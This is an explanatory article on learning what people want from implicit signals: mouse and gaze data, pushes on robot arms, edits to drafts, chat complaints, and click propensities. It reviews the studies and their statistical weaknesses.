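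The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers picked the 50 features using all the data, including the choices they later tested the model on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The model was much worse at predicting the 1-to-5 score a worker gave a single answer, and explained only about 5% of the variation in those scores.

### Why the mouse predicts preference

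Mouse pointer movements gave evidence of which answer workers preferred, probably because scrolling kept the pointer in the text box of a long answer, so that it recorded which answer a person was reading and how far they had got. Workers who read further into an answer were more likely to prefer it, though the effect leveled off near the beginning and the end.

Short answers didn't require scrolling, and the pointer's position was only weakly related to where people were looking. When the researchers trained separate models for short, medium and long answers, the model for short answers relied much more on gaze.

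If scrolling accounts for most of the signal, developers could record the scroll position directly. That would also work on phones, which have no pointer, and wouldn't need a webcam or a log of every mouse movement. Chang and colleagues did not test scroll position by itself, so we don't know how much of the accuracy would remain.

Reading further isn't always a sign of approval. A person may scroll to the end of a bad answer because she is still looking for the fact she asked about, or stop after one line of a good answer because she has found it. Stopping early for this reason is a small-scale form of good abandonment. It probably happened less in IFLLM than it would in everyday use, because the researchers told workers to avoid simple factual questions.

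Other features of the study also make it unlike ordinary use:

- The workers were paid, and they asked about topics they might never have looked up otherwise. Someone with a real problem may read less patiently, or far more carefully.
- The 90-second minimum kept people on the page who might have left, so the data contain almost no natural abandonment.
- Workers had to judge every answer before they could continue. They were reading in order to compare, which few people do when they use a chatbot.
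- The researchers removed workers who had looked at too little of the text or written poor summaries. In everyday use, people who barely read the answer are among those a developer most needs to understand.

The forced ratings raise another problem because the preference questions were underneath the answers, so workers had to move the pointer down to respond. Some features excluded the time when the software estimated that workers were responding or typing, but others covered the whole period. The model may therefore have picked up some movements workers made after they had decided, much as the last look before a key press can follow a silent decision.

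Twenty-seven people completed 80% of the tasks. Some workers read steadily to the end, some reread parts of the text, and some hardly read at all. Workers read the left answer faster than the right one, which would distort any simple comparison of reading times.

### Training on predicted preferences

The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small language models with direct preference optimization. GPT-4.1 mini, a larger model, scored their answers to 300 test questions from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared these scores with the models' scores before this training.

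| Source of the preference labels | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Average gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own choices | not applicable | 0.11 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data made the predictions slightly more accurate but cut the gain from training almost in half, from 0.35 to 0.19. Chang and colleagues suspect that the random forest had fitted noise in the webcam data, which was especially harmful on long answers. Chance may also have contributed, since the difference is only about twice its standard error.

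The last row is more puzzling because training on the random forest's mouse-based predictions worked better than training on the workers' choices, even though the forest had learned to imitate those choices and got more than a third of them wrong. The researchers attribute this to the predictions' confidence levels, which let training give more weight to the clearer cases. The workers' choices had no such weights. But the predictions from text and from gaze also came with confidence levels and produced gains of only 0.12 and 0.11, so confidence can't be the whole explanation.

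Another possibility is that GPT-4.1 mini's scores reflect different criteria from the workers' preferences. If this judge gives higher scores to answers that people scroll through, for example, training on mouse data could raise the trained model's scores without making its answers any closer to what the workers preferred.

A small check with human judges gives some support to the result. Crowdworkers compared the answers one of the eight models gave to 30 questions before and after training. After training on mouse and gaze data, the model's answers got a higher overall rating in 37% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. After training on predictions from text, the figures were 25% and 32%. But the researchers did not run this check on the version trained without gaze, which GPT-4.1 mini had scored highest. The human judges also agreed only weakly with each other.

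A developer using this method would also need a steady supply of readers. An ordinary reward model can score an answer that nobody has read, but the random forest needs a record of someone reading it. Each time the language model changes, people have to read its new answers before the developer can train on them.

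## Learning from corrections to robots and to text

A user who corrects a system shows at least one thing she would change, whereas a user who closes a web page doesn't show why. She may push a robot arm, edit a draft or tell a chatbot that it got something wrong. Like the request in the first section to label the y-axis, each correction is an explicit instruction about the current case but only implicit evidence of what she wants in general.

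### A push as evidence

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee to a table, and a woman sitting there pushes the arm down because she thinks it is holding the mug too high. Robots that people may touch commonly use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its planned path. The arm gives way while she pushes, which helps keep her safe. It returns to the planned path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing if she wants the mug to stay low.

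*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that a robot can learn what people want from how they push it, because they often push a robot arm when it is doing something wrong. The paper builds on work that Bajcsy and colleagues published in 2017 and 2018. Suppose a woman pushes down on an arm that is carrying a mug. That push is more probable if she wants the mug low than if she is happy with its height, so the robot can use it to revise its estimate of her goal. A robot that uses only impedance control wastes this evidence, because it treats every push as a disturbance, like a bump from a passing elbow. Learning nothing is the right response to a real bump, which is equally probable whatever she wants and so has a likelihood ratio of 1.

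To do this, the software describes every path by a few features, such as how high the mug travels. Let Φ(path) be the list of feature values for a path, and θ the list of weights for how much she cares about each feature. The value of a path is θ · Φ(path), the sum of each feature value times its weight. The robot is given the features but not her weights, so it starts with an estimate, θ₀, and plans the path with the highest value under that estimate.

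Calculating the best response exactly would take too long for a robot arm that has to react during the push, so Losey and colleagues simplify the calculation in four steps.

1. The software turns the push into a complete path. It bends the planned path at the point of the push and carries the bend smoothly to the points before and after it, like an elastic band with both ends fixed. The result, the corrected path, stands for what she would have liked the robot to do.
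2. It assumes that she probably finds the corrected path better, and that she avoids unnecessary effort:

 P(corrected path | θ) ≈ e^(θ · Φ(corrected) − θ · Φ(planned) − effort)

3. It assumes that her true weights are probably close to θ₀. In logarithms, this subtracts |θ − θ₀|² / 2α, where α sets how far one push can move the estimate.
4. It looks for the most probable weights, which are those that maximize

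 θ · (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)) − |θ − θ₀|² / 2α

The effort has dropped out because it does not depend on θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

new θ = θ₀ + α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

The robot raises the weight of any feature that the corrected path has more of than the planned one, and lowers the weight of any feature it has less of. It then plans the rest of the task with the new weights. Because the correction changes the robot's goal and not just its path, it also affects parts of the task where the person didn't intervene. For example, if the person pushes the arm closer to one table, it will also pass closer to the next.

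Ten people at the University of California, Berkeley tried this method on a real robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing than with impedance control, and the arm performed the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the impedance-controlled arm 1.7. They did not find the learning arm more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

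The researchers chose the goal, told participants to correct the arm and showed them the path it should take. The study therefore shows that the arm can learn from people who know what they want and intend to teach it. It can't show how often a push in an ordinary kitchen is a correction rather than an accidental bump.

### When one push changes two things

It is hard to change only one thing when pushing a robot arm. Suppose the robot tracks the cup's height and its distance from a laptop, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It already gives distance a weight of 0.2, which is what the woman wants, but it gives height no weight. When she pushes the cup down, she also drags it a little towards the laptop. The table shows what the robot learns if α is 1.

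| | Cup height | Distance from laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Corrected path | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Difference | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Weights before the push | 0 | 0.2 |
| Weights after updating both | −0.4 | 0 |
| Weights after updating only the larger change | −0.4 | 0.2 |

If the robot updates both weights, it learns to carry the cup low, but it also stops taking distance from the laptop into account. A second push with the same side effect would bring the distance weight to −0.2, and the robot would start to favor paths near the laptop. She would then have to push it away again to correct a change she didn't intend.

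Losey and colleagues' remedy is to assume that each push is meant to change one feature, and to update only the weight of the feature that changed most. This rule gives the right answer in the last row of the table. In a simulation with a clumsy user who tended to pull the arm towards herself, it cut the average number of time steps at which she had to correct the robot from 5.2 to 3.6. The rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the same woman had lowered the cup by 0.2 and accidentally dragged it 0.4 towards the laptop, the robot would have updated only the wrong weight.

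Twelve people compared the two rules on the real arm. When the robot had the wrong weights for both the cup's height and its tilt, learning one feature at a time brought it closer to the right ones. When only the height weight was wrong, the one-feature rule changed the tilt weight less but learned the height weight less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But their corrections did not take significantly less time or force, so the practical gain was modest.

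### Several pushes, and pushes that nothing explains

A person may need more than one push to show a robot what she wants. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person wants them to take it to the other side without squeezing or stretching it, but she can push only one arm at a time. Her first push moves one arm the right way but distorts the bag, and her second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets each push separately will infer from the first that she doesn't mind the bag being distorted.

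Li and colleagues' method scores the whole sequence. It adds up the value of the path after each push, giving less weight to earlier ones, and subtracts the effort. It then compares this score with the best score possible under each goal with the same number of pushes. If her goal includes protecting the bag, even the best sequence has to distort it briefly, so the first push is no longer strong evidence against that goal.

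Nine people corrected the arms five times each, and the software had to identify their goal from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it analyzed the corrections as a sequence and 31% when it analyzed each one separately, which is no better than guessing. A third method used only the final path and was right 53% of the time. In a simpler web-based task with a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, because people could correct everything they wanted to. A practical drawback of the sequence method is that the software has to calculate the best possible score for each candidate goal in advance, which is easier with three candidates than with the many goals a person might have at home.

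All of these methods assume that the robot's model already includes whatever the user is trying to correct. Suppose she pushes the arm away from a vase, but the robot tracks only the arm's height and its distance from the laptop. It will attribute the push to whichever of these happened to change. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because the robot is uncertain only about which of its known goals is right, and none of them is. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot first estimate how well any known goal explains the push, then use that estimate to determine how it learns from the push.

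A number β that multiplies the values in the choice formula can represent this confidence. In the earlier joystick example, pushing up had a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favor of the upper cup. With β at 0.1, the ratio falls to 1.35, so the robot hardly changes its estimate. It still has no information about the vase, but it avoids learning something false about the laptop.

### Demonstrations, corrections and the off switch

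A push is only one of many ways in which people reveal what they want from a robot. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers most of those that researchers had studied. It treats each behavior as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody presented the options to the person. "Reward" here means how good an outcome is for her, and each option stands for the robot behavior that it leads to:

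P(option | reward) = e^(β · reward of that option) / sum of e^(β · reward) over all options

Using a new kind of behavior as evidence requires specifying what else the person could have done and what each of those options would mean for the robot.

| Behavior | Options | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two paths | The two paths | The path itself |
| Demonstrating a task | Every path she could have shown | The path itself |
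| Pushing the arm | Every push she could have made | The planned path, bent by that push |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or finishing its plan |
| Rewarding or punishing | Reward or punishment | The path it took, or the path she expected |

The software can learn what the user prefers from a press of the off switch only if it accounts for her other option, which was to let the robot carry on. The press then shows that she probably preferred stopping to whatever was about to happen. If β is 1 and finishing the plan would have been three units worse for her than stopping, she presses the switch with probability 0.95. If finishing would have been three units better, she presses it with probability 0.05. The press is therefore strong evidence against the plan, but it doesn't show whether the problem was the height, the laptop or something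 else.

The formula also covers spoken instructions. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but the speaker is less likely to have meant that, because she could have told it to stand still.

The weakness of the approach, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the software usually can't observe a person's options and has to assume them. Suppose a woman with a weak arm moves the robot by 2 cm because she can't move it further. If the software assumes that she could have moved it 20 cm, it will conclude that she wanted a small change. The grocery-bag robot made a related mistake when it judged pushes separately, because it treated a distorted bag as its user's choice even though she couldn't have moved both arms at once.

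Almost any behavior looks rational for some set of options, so the formula makes assumptions explicit but doesn't show that they are true. It also suggests further sources of evidence, such as which correction a user chooses when a robot accepts several kinds. If a user hits the off switch when she could have nudged the arm, the plan was probably too bad for a nudge to fix. That inference fails if she didn't know the arm responds to nudges.

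### Edits to a draft

An edit to a text has the same structure as a push on a robot's arm, with the draft as the planned path and the edited version as the corrected one. But nobody has a short list of features that covers everything a person might want from an email. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) replaced the feature weights with descriptions in words, such as "bullet points" or "informal tone".

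The CIPHER method uses a language model in three ways. When the user asks for a summary or an email, the software finds the most similar past requests, and the model combines the preferences stored with them into one description and writes a draft to fit it. If the user changes more than a small part of the draft, the model proposes a preference that would explain the edits, and the software stores it for future requests. The user can read and change these descriptions, which would be difficult with a list of weights.

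The researchers tested CIPHER on a user simulated by GPT-4, whose preferences depended on the source of the document. For example, the user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for young children for news articles. CIPHER was not given the document's source. The researchers counted how many tokens (words or parts of words) the user inserted, deleted or replaced across 200 requests.

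| Method | Tokens edited in summaries | Tokens edited in emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Knowing the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. The reduction for summaries was only 37% of what knowing the true preference would have achieved. A single style poorly suits a person who wants playful stories in one case and terse notes in another, and two simpler methods that learned one preference for all documents did worse on summaries than no learning at all.

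Users may make fewer edits even when the software has misunderstood them. For the best email version, the learned description was closest to the right preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The preferences for different emails overlapped, so a description that fitted the wrong kind of email may still have produced a usable draft.

The tests with people were small. Seven acquaintances of the researchers compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best rival method's. Three other people edited summaries to fit a preference that the researchers had assigned. Nobody tested the method on people editing their own emails, where an edit can have causes other than a preference. Someone who changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" and shortens the same sentence has corrected a fact and perhaps expressed a preference. The software has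 to separate the two, like the robot with the cup.

### Corrections in chat logs

Chatbot users rarely edit an answer in place and instead write another message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* sorts messages that criticize an answer into the same four types as Don-Yehiya and colleagues do.

| Type | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "By house, I mean apartments" | The answer missed what she meant |
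| Pointing out an error and giving the correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | What was wrong, and what would be right |
| Pointing out an error without a correction | "That is incorrect" | Only that she thinks something is wrong |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | Doubt, or a need for more detail |

Some of these types help more than others. In a further test with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a small model three levels of feedback. The share of errors the model repaired rose by 32 percentage points when the feedback included the correction, by 17 when it only identified the problem, and by 10 when it only indicated that the answer was wrong.

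Liu, Zhang and Choi labeled about a hundred conversations by hand and report that more than half of users' later messages contain feedback. The share in ordinary conversations may be lower, because most of the labeled conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had used for feedback examples.

Praise is rarer than complaint and can be a misleading training signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore reward some answers it should not have given.

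### Do complaints make a model better?

The two groups disagree about whether such messages are useful, and they tested the question differently.

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether training on complaints could improve a model. They used software to search two collections of chat logs, LMSYS and WildChat, for answers that had drawn a complaint. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two new versions of each answer, one using only the original question and the other also using the old answer and the complaint. They trained two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on up to 20,000 of these new answers. GPT-4 then scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users.

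| Model and source of the conversations | Short questions: without complaint | Short questions: with complaint | Long questions: without complaint | Long questions: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four comparisons on short questions and hurt in all four on long ones. The researchers suggest that the long questions spelled out what the user wanted, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may have followed those instructions less closely. Their explanation is plausible because the training paired the original question with an answer to a later request. In the earlier pasta example, the model would learn to give vegan recipes to people who never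 asked for them.

Faulty detection is another possible reason. In a check against human labels on whole conversations, only 30% of the messages the detector classed as negative feedback were really negative. If it did no better on the training data, many of the supposed complaints were ordinary follow-up questions.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps a model repair the answer it is about. They first removed complaints that reflected one person's taste or circumstances, such as the vegan request, which left about half. They then had a large and a small model revise the answers in 1,000 real examples, with and without the complaint. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision fixed the problem. The large model resolved 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it. For the small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

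When the same judge compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, it usually preferred the one written without the complaint. For the large model, it chose that revision in 55% of comparisons and the one written with the complaint in 33%. Even in the 215 cases where only the revision written with the complaint had resolved the problem, the judge chose that revision just 34% of the time. The figure for the small model was 54%. Revisions written without a complaint contained more style changes, such as tidier formatting, and the researchers think the judge rewarded this polish and overlooked the error.

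These results depend on the check for whether a problem had been resolved, which was poor on real data. The researchers compared the check with a human annotator's decisions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.81 on 94 examples with planted errors but only 0.24 on 63 real ones. If both judges called 60% of revisions successful, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and about 64% of the time with a kappa of 0.24.

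Random mistakes in the check would make the benefit of complaints look smaller than it is, but the mistakes may not be random. The judge looked for signs that the revision had responded to the complaint, so a model that had also read the complaint could satisfy the judge by repeating its wording. Users can also be wrong, so an answer that follows a mistaken complaint may be worse than the original. The gains of 19 and 27 percentage points on real data are therefore rough estimates that could be too high or too low.

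The same weakness affects the evidence against AI judges. An unreliable check produces especially many wrong labels among cases where one revision passes and the other fails, so some of the judge's choices that were counted as mistakes may have been correct. The planted errors give firmer evidence. There too, the judge chose the repaired answer in only 55% of the cases where the large model had needed feedback to fix the error, compared with 81% for the small model, whose failures were easier to spot.

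The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a complaint can help repair one answer and still be poor training data for answering other questions. Liu, Zhang and Choi also relied on an AI judge, so biased judging may explain part of their result, but the same judge gave models trained with complaints higher scores on the short questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training as well, but they did not train a model. For now, there is good evidence that a chatbot should use a complaint to fix the answer the user complained about, but only weak evidence that training on complaints improves the chatbot in general.

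### When nobody corrects anything

Most answers draw no complaint, but that doesn't mean they all succeeded. When a user leaves a draft almost unchanged, CIPHER stores the preference it used for that draft as correct. This worked in the simulation because the simulated user checked every draft and edited any that didn't match its preferences. A real person may send a mediocre email unedited because she is late for a meeting.

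In Jeon and colleagues' framework, doing nothing can be a choice, but only if the person was able to choose. Letting a robot continue is evidence that she finds its plan acceptable if she is watching with her hand on the off switch, but not if she is in another room. Even when she is watching, correcting the robot takes effort. Losey and colleagues assume that people weigh this effort and push the robot only when the improvement is worth it. Under that assumption, a missing push shows at most that the robot's path is not much worse than she would like.

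A chatbot user who doesn't complain about a bad answer may have missed the error, fixed it in her own document, or given up and left. Suppose 70% of answers are good, and users complain about 20% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. A complaint then raises the probability that the answer is bad from 30% to 81%. Silence raises the probability that it is good only from 70% to 74%, because users also stay silent about 80% of the bad answers.

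People can object only to errors they notice, and they often ask questions because they don't know the answer. A developer who counted the absence of a complaint as approval would therefore reward convincing falsehoods more often than obvious ones.

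## Testing a signal across people, devices and tasks

To find out how often silence means approval, a developer has to ask some of the users who stayed silent. Glances, pauses and long visits need the same check. The result holds only for the kinds of people, devices and tasks in the test, so a signal that works in one laboratory may fail elsewhere.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Decide exactly what the signal should predict. "Is she frustrated?" is too vague to test, but "Would she rate this answer 1 or 2 out of 5 if we asked her now?" is precise enough.
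2. Put that question to a sample of users at random moments. If the software asks only when it suspects a problem, the developer never learns how many problems it misses.
3. Test the software on people whose data played no part in training. If a person's trials appear in both the training set and the test set, the software can score well by learning her habits, which won't help with a new user. For a product that has to work with new devices or tasks, hold out whole devices and tasks too.
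4. Compare the result with a baseline that ignores the signal, such as always guessing the more common answer. In the stool-assembly study, Belcamino and colleagues compared gaze with motion sensors, and the robot's waits averaged 83 seconds with gaze and 80 with the sensors. Gaze could apparently replace the sensors there, but the researchers did not test a robot that simply delivered parts at fixed intervals.
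5. Check the software's probabilities. If it gives 200 users a 70% chance of being satisfied, about 140 of them should say they are. Statisticians call this calibration, which has nothing to do with calibrating an eye tracker.
6. Repeat the test whenever the interface changes. The mouse signal in the chatbot study probably came mostly from scrolling, so a redesign that removed the scroll box could remove the signal too.

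### When most alarms are false

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 66% of satisfied users and 66% of dissatisfied ones, and 10% of users are dissatisfied. Out of 1,000 users, it flags 66 of the 100 who are dissatisfied and 306 of the 900 who are satisfied. Only 66 of its 372 flags, or about 18%, are correct.

Researchers often test detectors on data in which positive and negative cases are about equally common, which makes the alarms look far more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. The table shows the share of alarms that are correct.

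| Detector's accuracy for both groups | If 50% are dissatisfied | If 10% are dissatisfied | If 2% are dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 66% | 18% | 4% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% | 8% |
| 95% | 95% | 68% | 28% |

### Disagreement with image captions

*Do You (Dis)agree With Me?* (Mohamed Selim, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can tell from people's eyes and faces that they disagree with an AI system. Thirty participants looked at photographs with captions they were told came from a machine learning model. Half the captions contained one wrong word, such as "cow" instead of "dog". Two groups saw the same photographs, but each photograph had the correct caption for one group and the wrong caption for the other, so the photographs could not explain a difference in gaze. An eye tracker and a camera recorded participants as they agreed or disagreed with each caption, which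 took them 4.75 seconds on average.

The target was each participant's opinion of whether the caption was correct, not whether it actually was. Participants judged 89% of the captions correctly on average, but one got only 46% right.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on agreements and on disagreements. Guessing scores 50%. They tested general models on people who were not in the training data, and personal models on other trials by the same person.

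| What the model used | General model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 50% | 52% |
| Gaze and face | 52% | 54% |
| Gaze | 55% | 57% |
| Gaze, after further tuning | 57% | 68% |

The 68% is probably too high, because the researchers tried three sets of gaze measures with three time windows and counted only the best of the nine combinations for each person. When they used the same combination for everyone, personal models averaged 62 to 63%.

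Picking the best of nine scores raises the average even if all nine combinations are equally good. Each person contributed about 136 trials, which gives each score a standard error of roughly four percentage points. If the nine scores were independent, chance alone would put the best one about six points above their average, which is close to the gain the researchers found. The scores come from the same trials, so chance should add less than that, but it could still explain much of the gain. The researchers report that each person's best combination was significantly better than the average of the others, but a person's best score is always at least as high as that average.

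The time windows are another reason for doubt. Each person's signal was tested on the full recording, the last 11 seconds and the last 3 seconds. About three quarters of the trials lasted under about six seconds, so the 11-second window was usually the same as the full recording. Yet six participants did best with the 11-second window and 13 with the full recording. A fairer test would choose each person's combination using some of their trials and score it on the rest.

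Even at 62%, the personal models beat the general one, which suggests that people differ in how their eyes behave when they disagree with a caption. But a personal model needs labels from its user, and each of these was trained on about 109 explicit answers. If people disagreed with 10% of captions instead of about half, roughly 12% of the general model's alarms would be correct, compared with 19% for the tuned personal models.

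The result for faces may depend largely on the task. Most participants kept a neutral expression throughout, as people might when the only mistake is one wrong word. A user who receives a dangerous or insulting answer may react more visibly. Mohamed Selim and colleagues conclude that detection reliable enough for real products remains an open problem.

### Locating the eyes with an ordinary camera

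The caption study used a laboratory tracker that recorded 250 gaze points per second, with participants seated 60 cm away. Most homes and robots have only an ordinary camera, so software has to estimate gaze from images of the face.

In *Gaze4HRI*, Sezer, Küçük and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods under conditions a robot might meet. They attached a camera to a robot arm and asked 52 people to look at known points on a table or at the camera. A motion-capture system tracked each person's head, so the researchers could calculate the true direction of gaze and compare it with each method's estimate in more than 600,000 video frames. They varied the lighting, the camera's position, and the angle between the head and the eyes.

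The most reliable method was PureGaze, trained on ETH-X-Gaze, a large and varied set of face images. The last column gives its average error as an offset on an object 60 cm away.

| Where people looked | Average error | Offset at 60 cm |
|---|---|---|
| At the robot's camera | 5.3° | 6 cm |
| At the far row of points on the table | 6.9° | 7 cm |
| At the middle row | 8.8° | 9 cm |
| At the near row | 15.0° | 16 cm |

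Every method did badly when people looked steeply down, because the eyelids then cover much of the eye. This is a serious weakness for a robot that hands people things, since people look down at whatever is in front of them. Sezer and colleagues suggest adding a second camera below eye level.

Other failures depended on the method. MCGaze's error grew by about a degree for every degree the eyes turned away from the head's direction, so the method was probably following the head more than the eyes. PureGaze's error averaged 12.9° on one side of the table and 8.9° on the other. A robot using PureGaze would misjudge objects more often on the side with the larger error, and a developer who tested only the other side would not find out.

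PureGaze's average errors of 5.3° to 15.0° are ten to thirty times the 0.5° of the glasses in the sandwich study. The comparison is rough, because errors with glasses also grow in real use and the camera methods weren't calibrated to each person. Testing both on the same people would give better evidence. A better tracker also can't supply information that eye movements don't contain, as the caption study's 57% on new people shows.

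### People unlike the average user

With PureGaze, the average error for points on the table in bright light was 10.2°, but the standard deviation between people was 9.4°. Because errors can't be negative, a spread this wide means the method worked fairly well for most people but failed badly for some.

Average accuracy can hide poor results for some users. If a detector is right 70% of the time for 95% of users and 40% of the time for the other 5%, its overall accuracy is 68.5%, even though it does worse than a coin toss for the smaller group. Developers should therefore look at accuracy for each person as well as the average.

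A test also needs the right participants. Their average age was 22.8 in the benchmark and 26.4 in the caption study, where everyone had normal or corrected vision. A random sample of 30 people has a 55% chance of including nobody with a condition that affects one person in 50.

There are good reasons to expect software built on such samples to misread other people:

- Someone with strabismus has eyes that point in different directions. The caption study averaged the positions of the two eyes, which for her could give a spot she isn't looking at. With nystagmus, the eyes move involuntarily, and software may never register a long fixation.
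- Many autistic people make less eye contact. Mohamed Selim and colleagues expected gaze to reveal disagreement partly because people in conversation tend to look away when they disagree. In someone who usually looks away, the same behavior would say little about her opinion.
- A person with an attention disorder may look away from an answer often and still want to read it. Software that relies on total looking time would underestimate her interest.
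- Older people tend to respond more slowly, and a motor impairment can delay a click or cut a reach short. A threshold set on students would count these users as hesitant.
- Facial expressions of disagreement vary between cultures, as Mohamed Selim and colleagues point out. Reading direction may matter too. In the snack study, most first looks went to the left, which may be less common among people who read from right to left.

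These predictions are based on how the software works, and neither study was designed to test them. Comparing each person only with herself helps when she clicks consistently slowly, but it wouldn't help with strabismus, because the software has the wrong location from the start.

### Correcting for what people saw

Even a large and varied sample of users gives misleading data if the system controls what they see. People click more on results at the top of a page, partly because many never look further down. A search engine that ranks results by how often people click them will keep the same results at the top, whatever their quality.

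*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, by Joachims and colleagues, corrects for this by giving more weight to clicks on results that people were unlikely to see. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains the reasoning behind this 2016 method. A person sees the result at a given position with some probability p, called the propensity, and clicks if she then judges it relevant:

P(click) = p × P(relevant)

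If each click counts as 1/p clicks, the propensity cancels out and the weighted total reflects relevance alone.

Suppose a search engine shows a page of results 1,000 times. Result A is at the top, where 90% of people see it, and gets 270 clicks. Result B is further down, where 30% see it, and gets 180. Dividing each result's clicks by the share of people who see it gives weighted totals of 270 / 0.9 = 300 for A and 180 / 0.3 = 600 for B, so B is relevant to twice as many people despite getting fewer clicks.

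The correction is accurate only if the propensities are. If the engineer believed that 60% of people saw B, its weighted total would be 300 and the two results would look equally good. Engineers can estimate propensities by showing the same results in different orders and comparing the clicks. No weight can correct for a result that nobody sees. If 1% of people see a result, each click on it counts as 100, so a single accidental click has a large effect. The formula also treats a result that someone saw and didn't click as irrelevant to her, which is wrong if she read the exchange rate on the results page and needed nothing more.

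### Reactions that never came

Chatbots have a similar problem. A user may copy an answer she likes, but she may also like an answer and not copy it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, present ImplicitRM, a method for training a reward model on such data. It assumes that a copy requires both liking and a tendency to react:

P(copy) = P(likes the answer) × P(would react)

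One neural network estimates the chance that a user likes an answer, and another the chance that she would react to it. If there is no copy, ImplicitRM combines the estimates to work out how likely it is that she liked the answer anyway. Suppose the first network puts the chance that she likes an answer at 0.7. The second puts the chance that she would react at 0.8 for a factual answer and 0.2 for casual chat. If she copies nothing, the chance that she liked it is

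factual answer: 0.7 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.44 ≈ 0.32

casual chat: 0.7 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.86 ≈ 0.65

The user not copying the response is fairly strong evidence against the factual answer but very weak evidence against the chat. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as training labels, updates both networks, and repeats the process.

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of explicit ratings, hiding most of the information to simulate users' copy actions. They then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained. On the UltraFeedback dataset, ImplicitRM explained 52%, the best rival method 48%, and a simple method that treated every missing copy action as dislike 15%. ImplicitRM's advantage over the simple method was largest when few satisfied users reacted, as is usual with chatbots.

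The method is unbiased only if it correctly estimates who liked the answer and who would have reacted, and data on copying alone can't guarantee that. If users copy 14% of a certain kind of answer, they might like 70% of those answers and copy 20% of the ones they like, or like 20% and copy 70% of the ones they like. Both explanations fit the data equally well. A search engine can measure propensities by reordering its results, but a chatbot has no equally simple way to vary how inclined a person is to copy. Asking a random sample of users who didn't react whether they liked the answer would help to distinguish liking from the tendency to copy.

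The simulation was also simpler than real use, because the chance of a reaction depended on the true rating, while in practice it may depend on whether the user is on a phone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every copy as a sign that the user liked the answer. Someone who pastes an answer into another chatbot to check it for errors may not like it.

### What people want and how they err

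The problem with copies is one case of a more general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that we can't infer what a person wants from their behavior without assuming something about how they make decisions.

They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose a woman reaches for a mug every morning. At least four explanations predict this perfectly:

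- She wants the mug and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid the mug and always does the opposite of what would satisfy her.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these movements regardless.
- She wants to make exactly these movements, for their own sake.

More observation doesn't help. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and even then, any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces that behavior.

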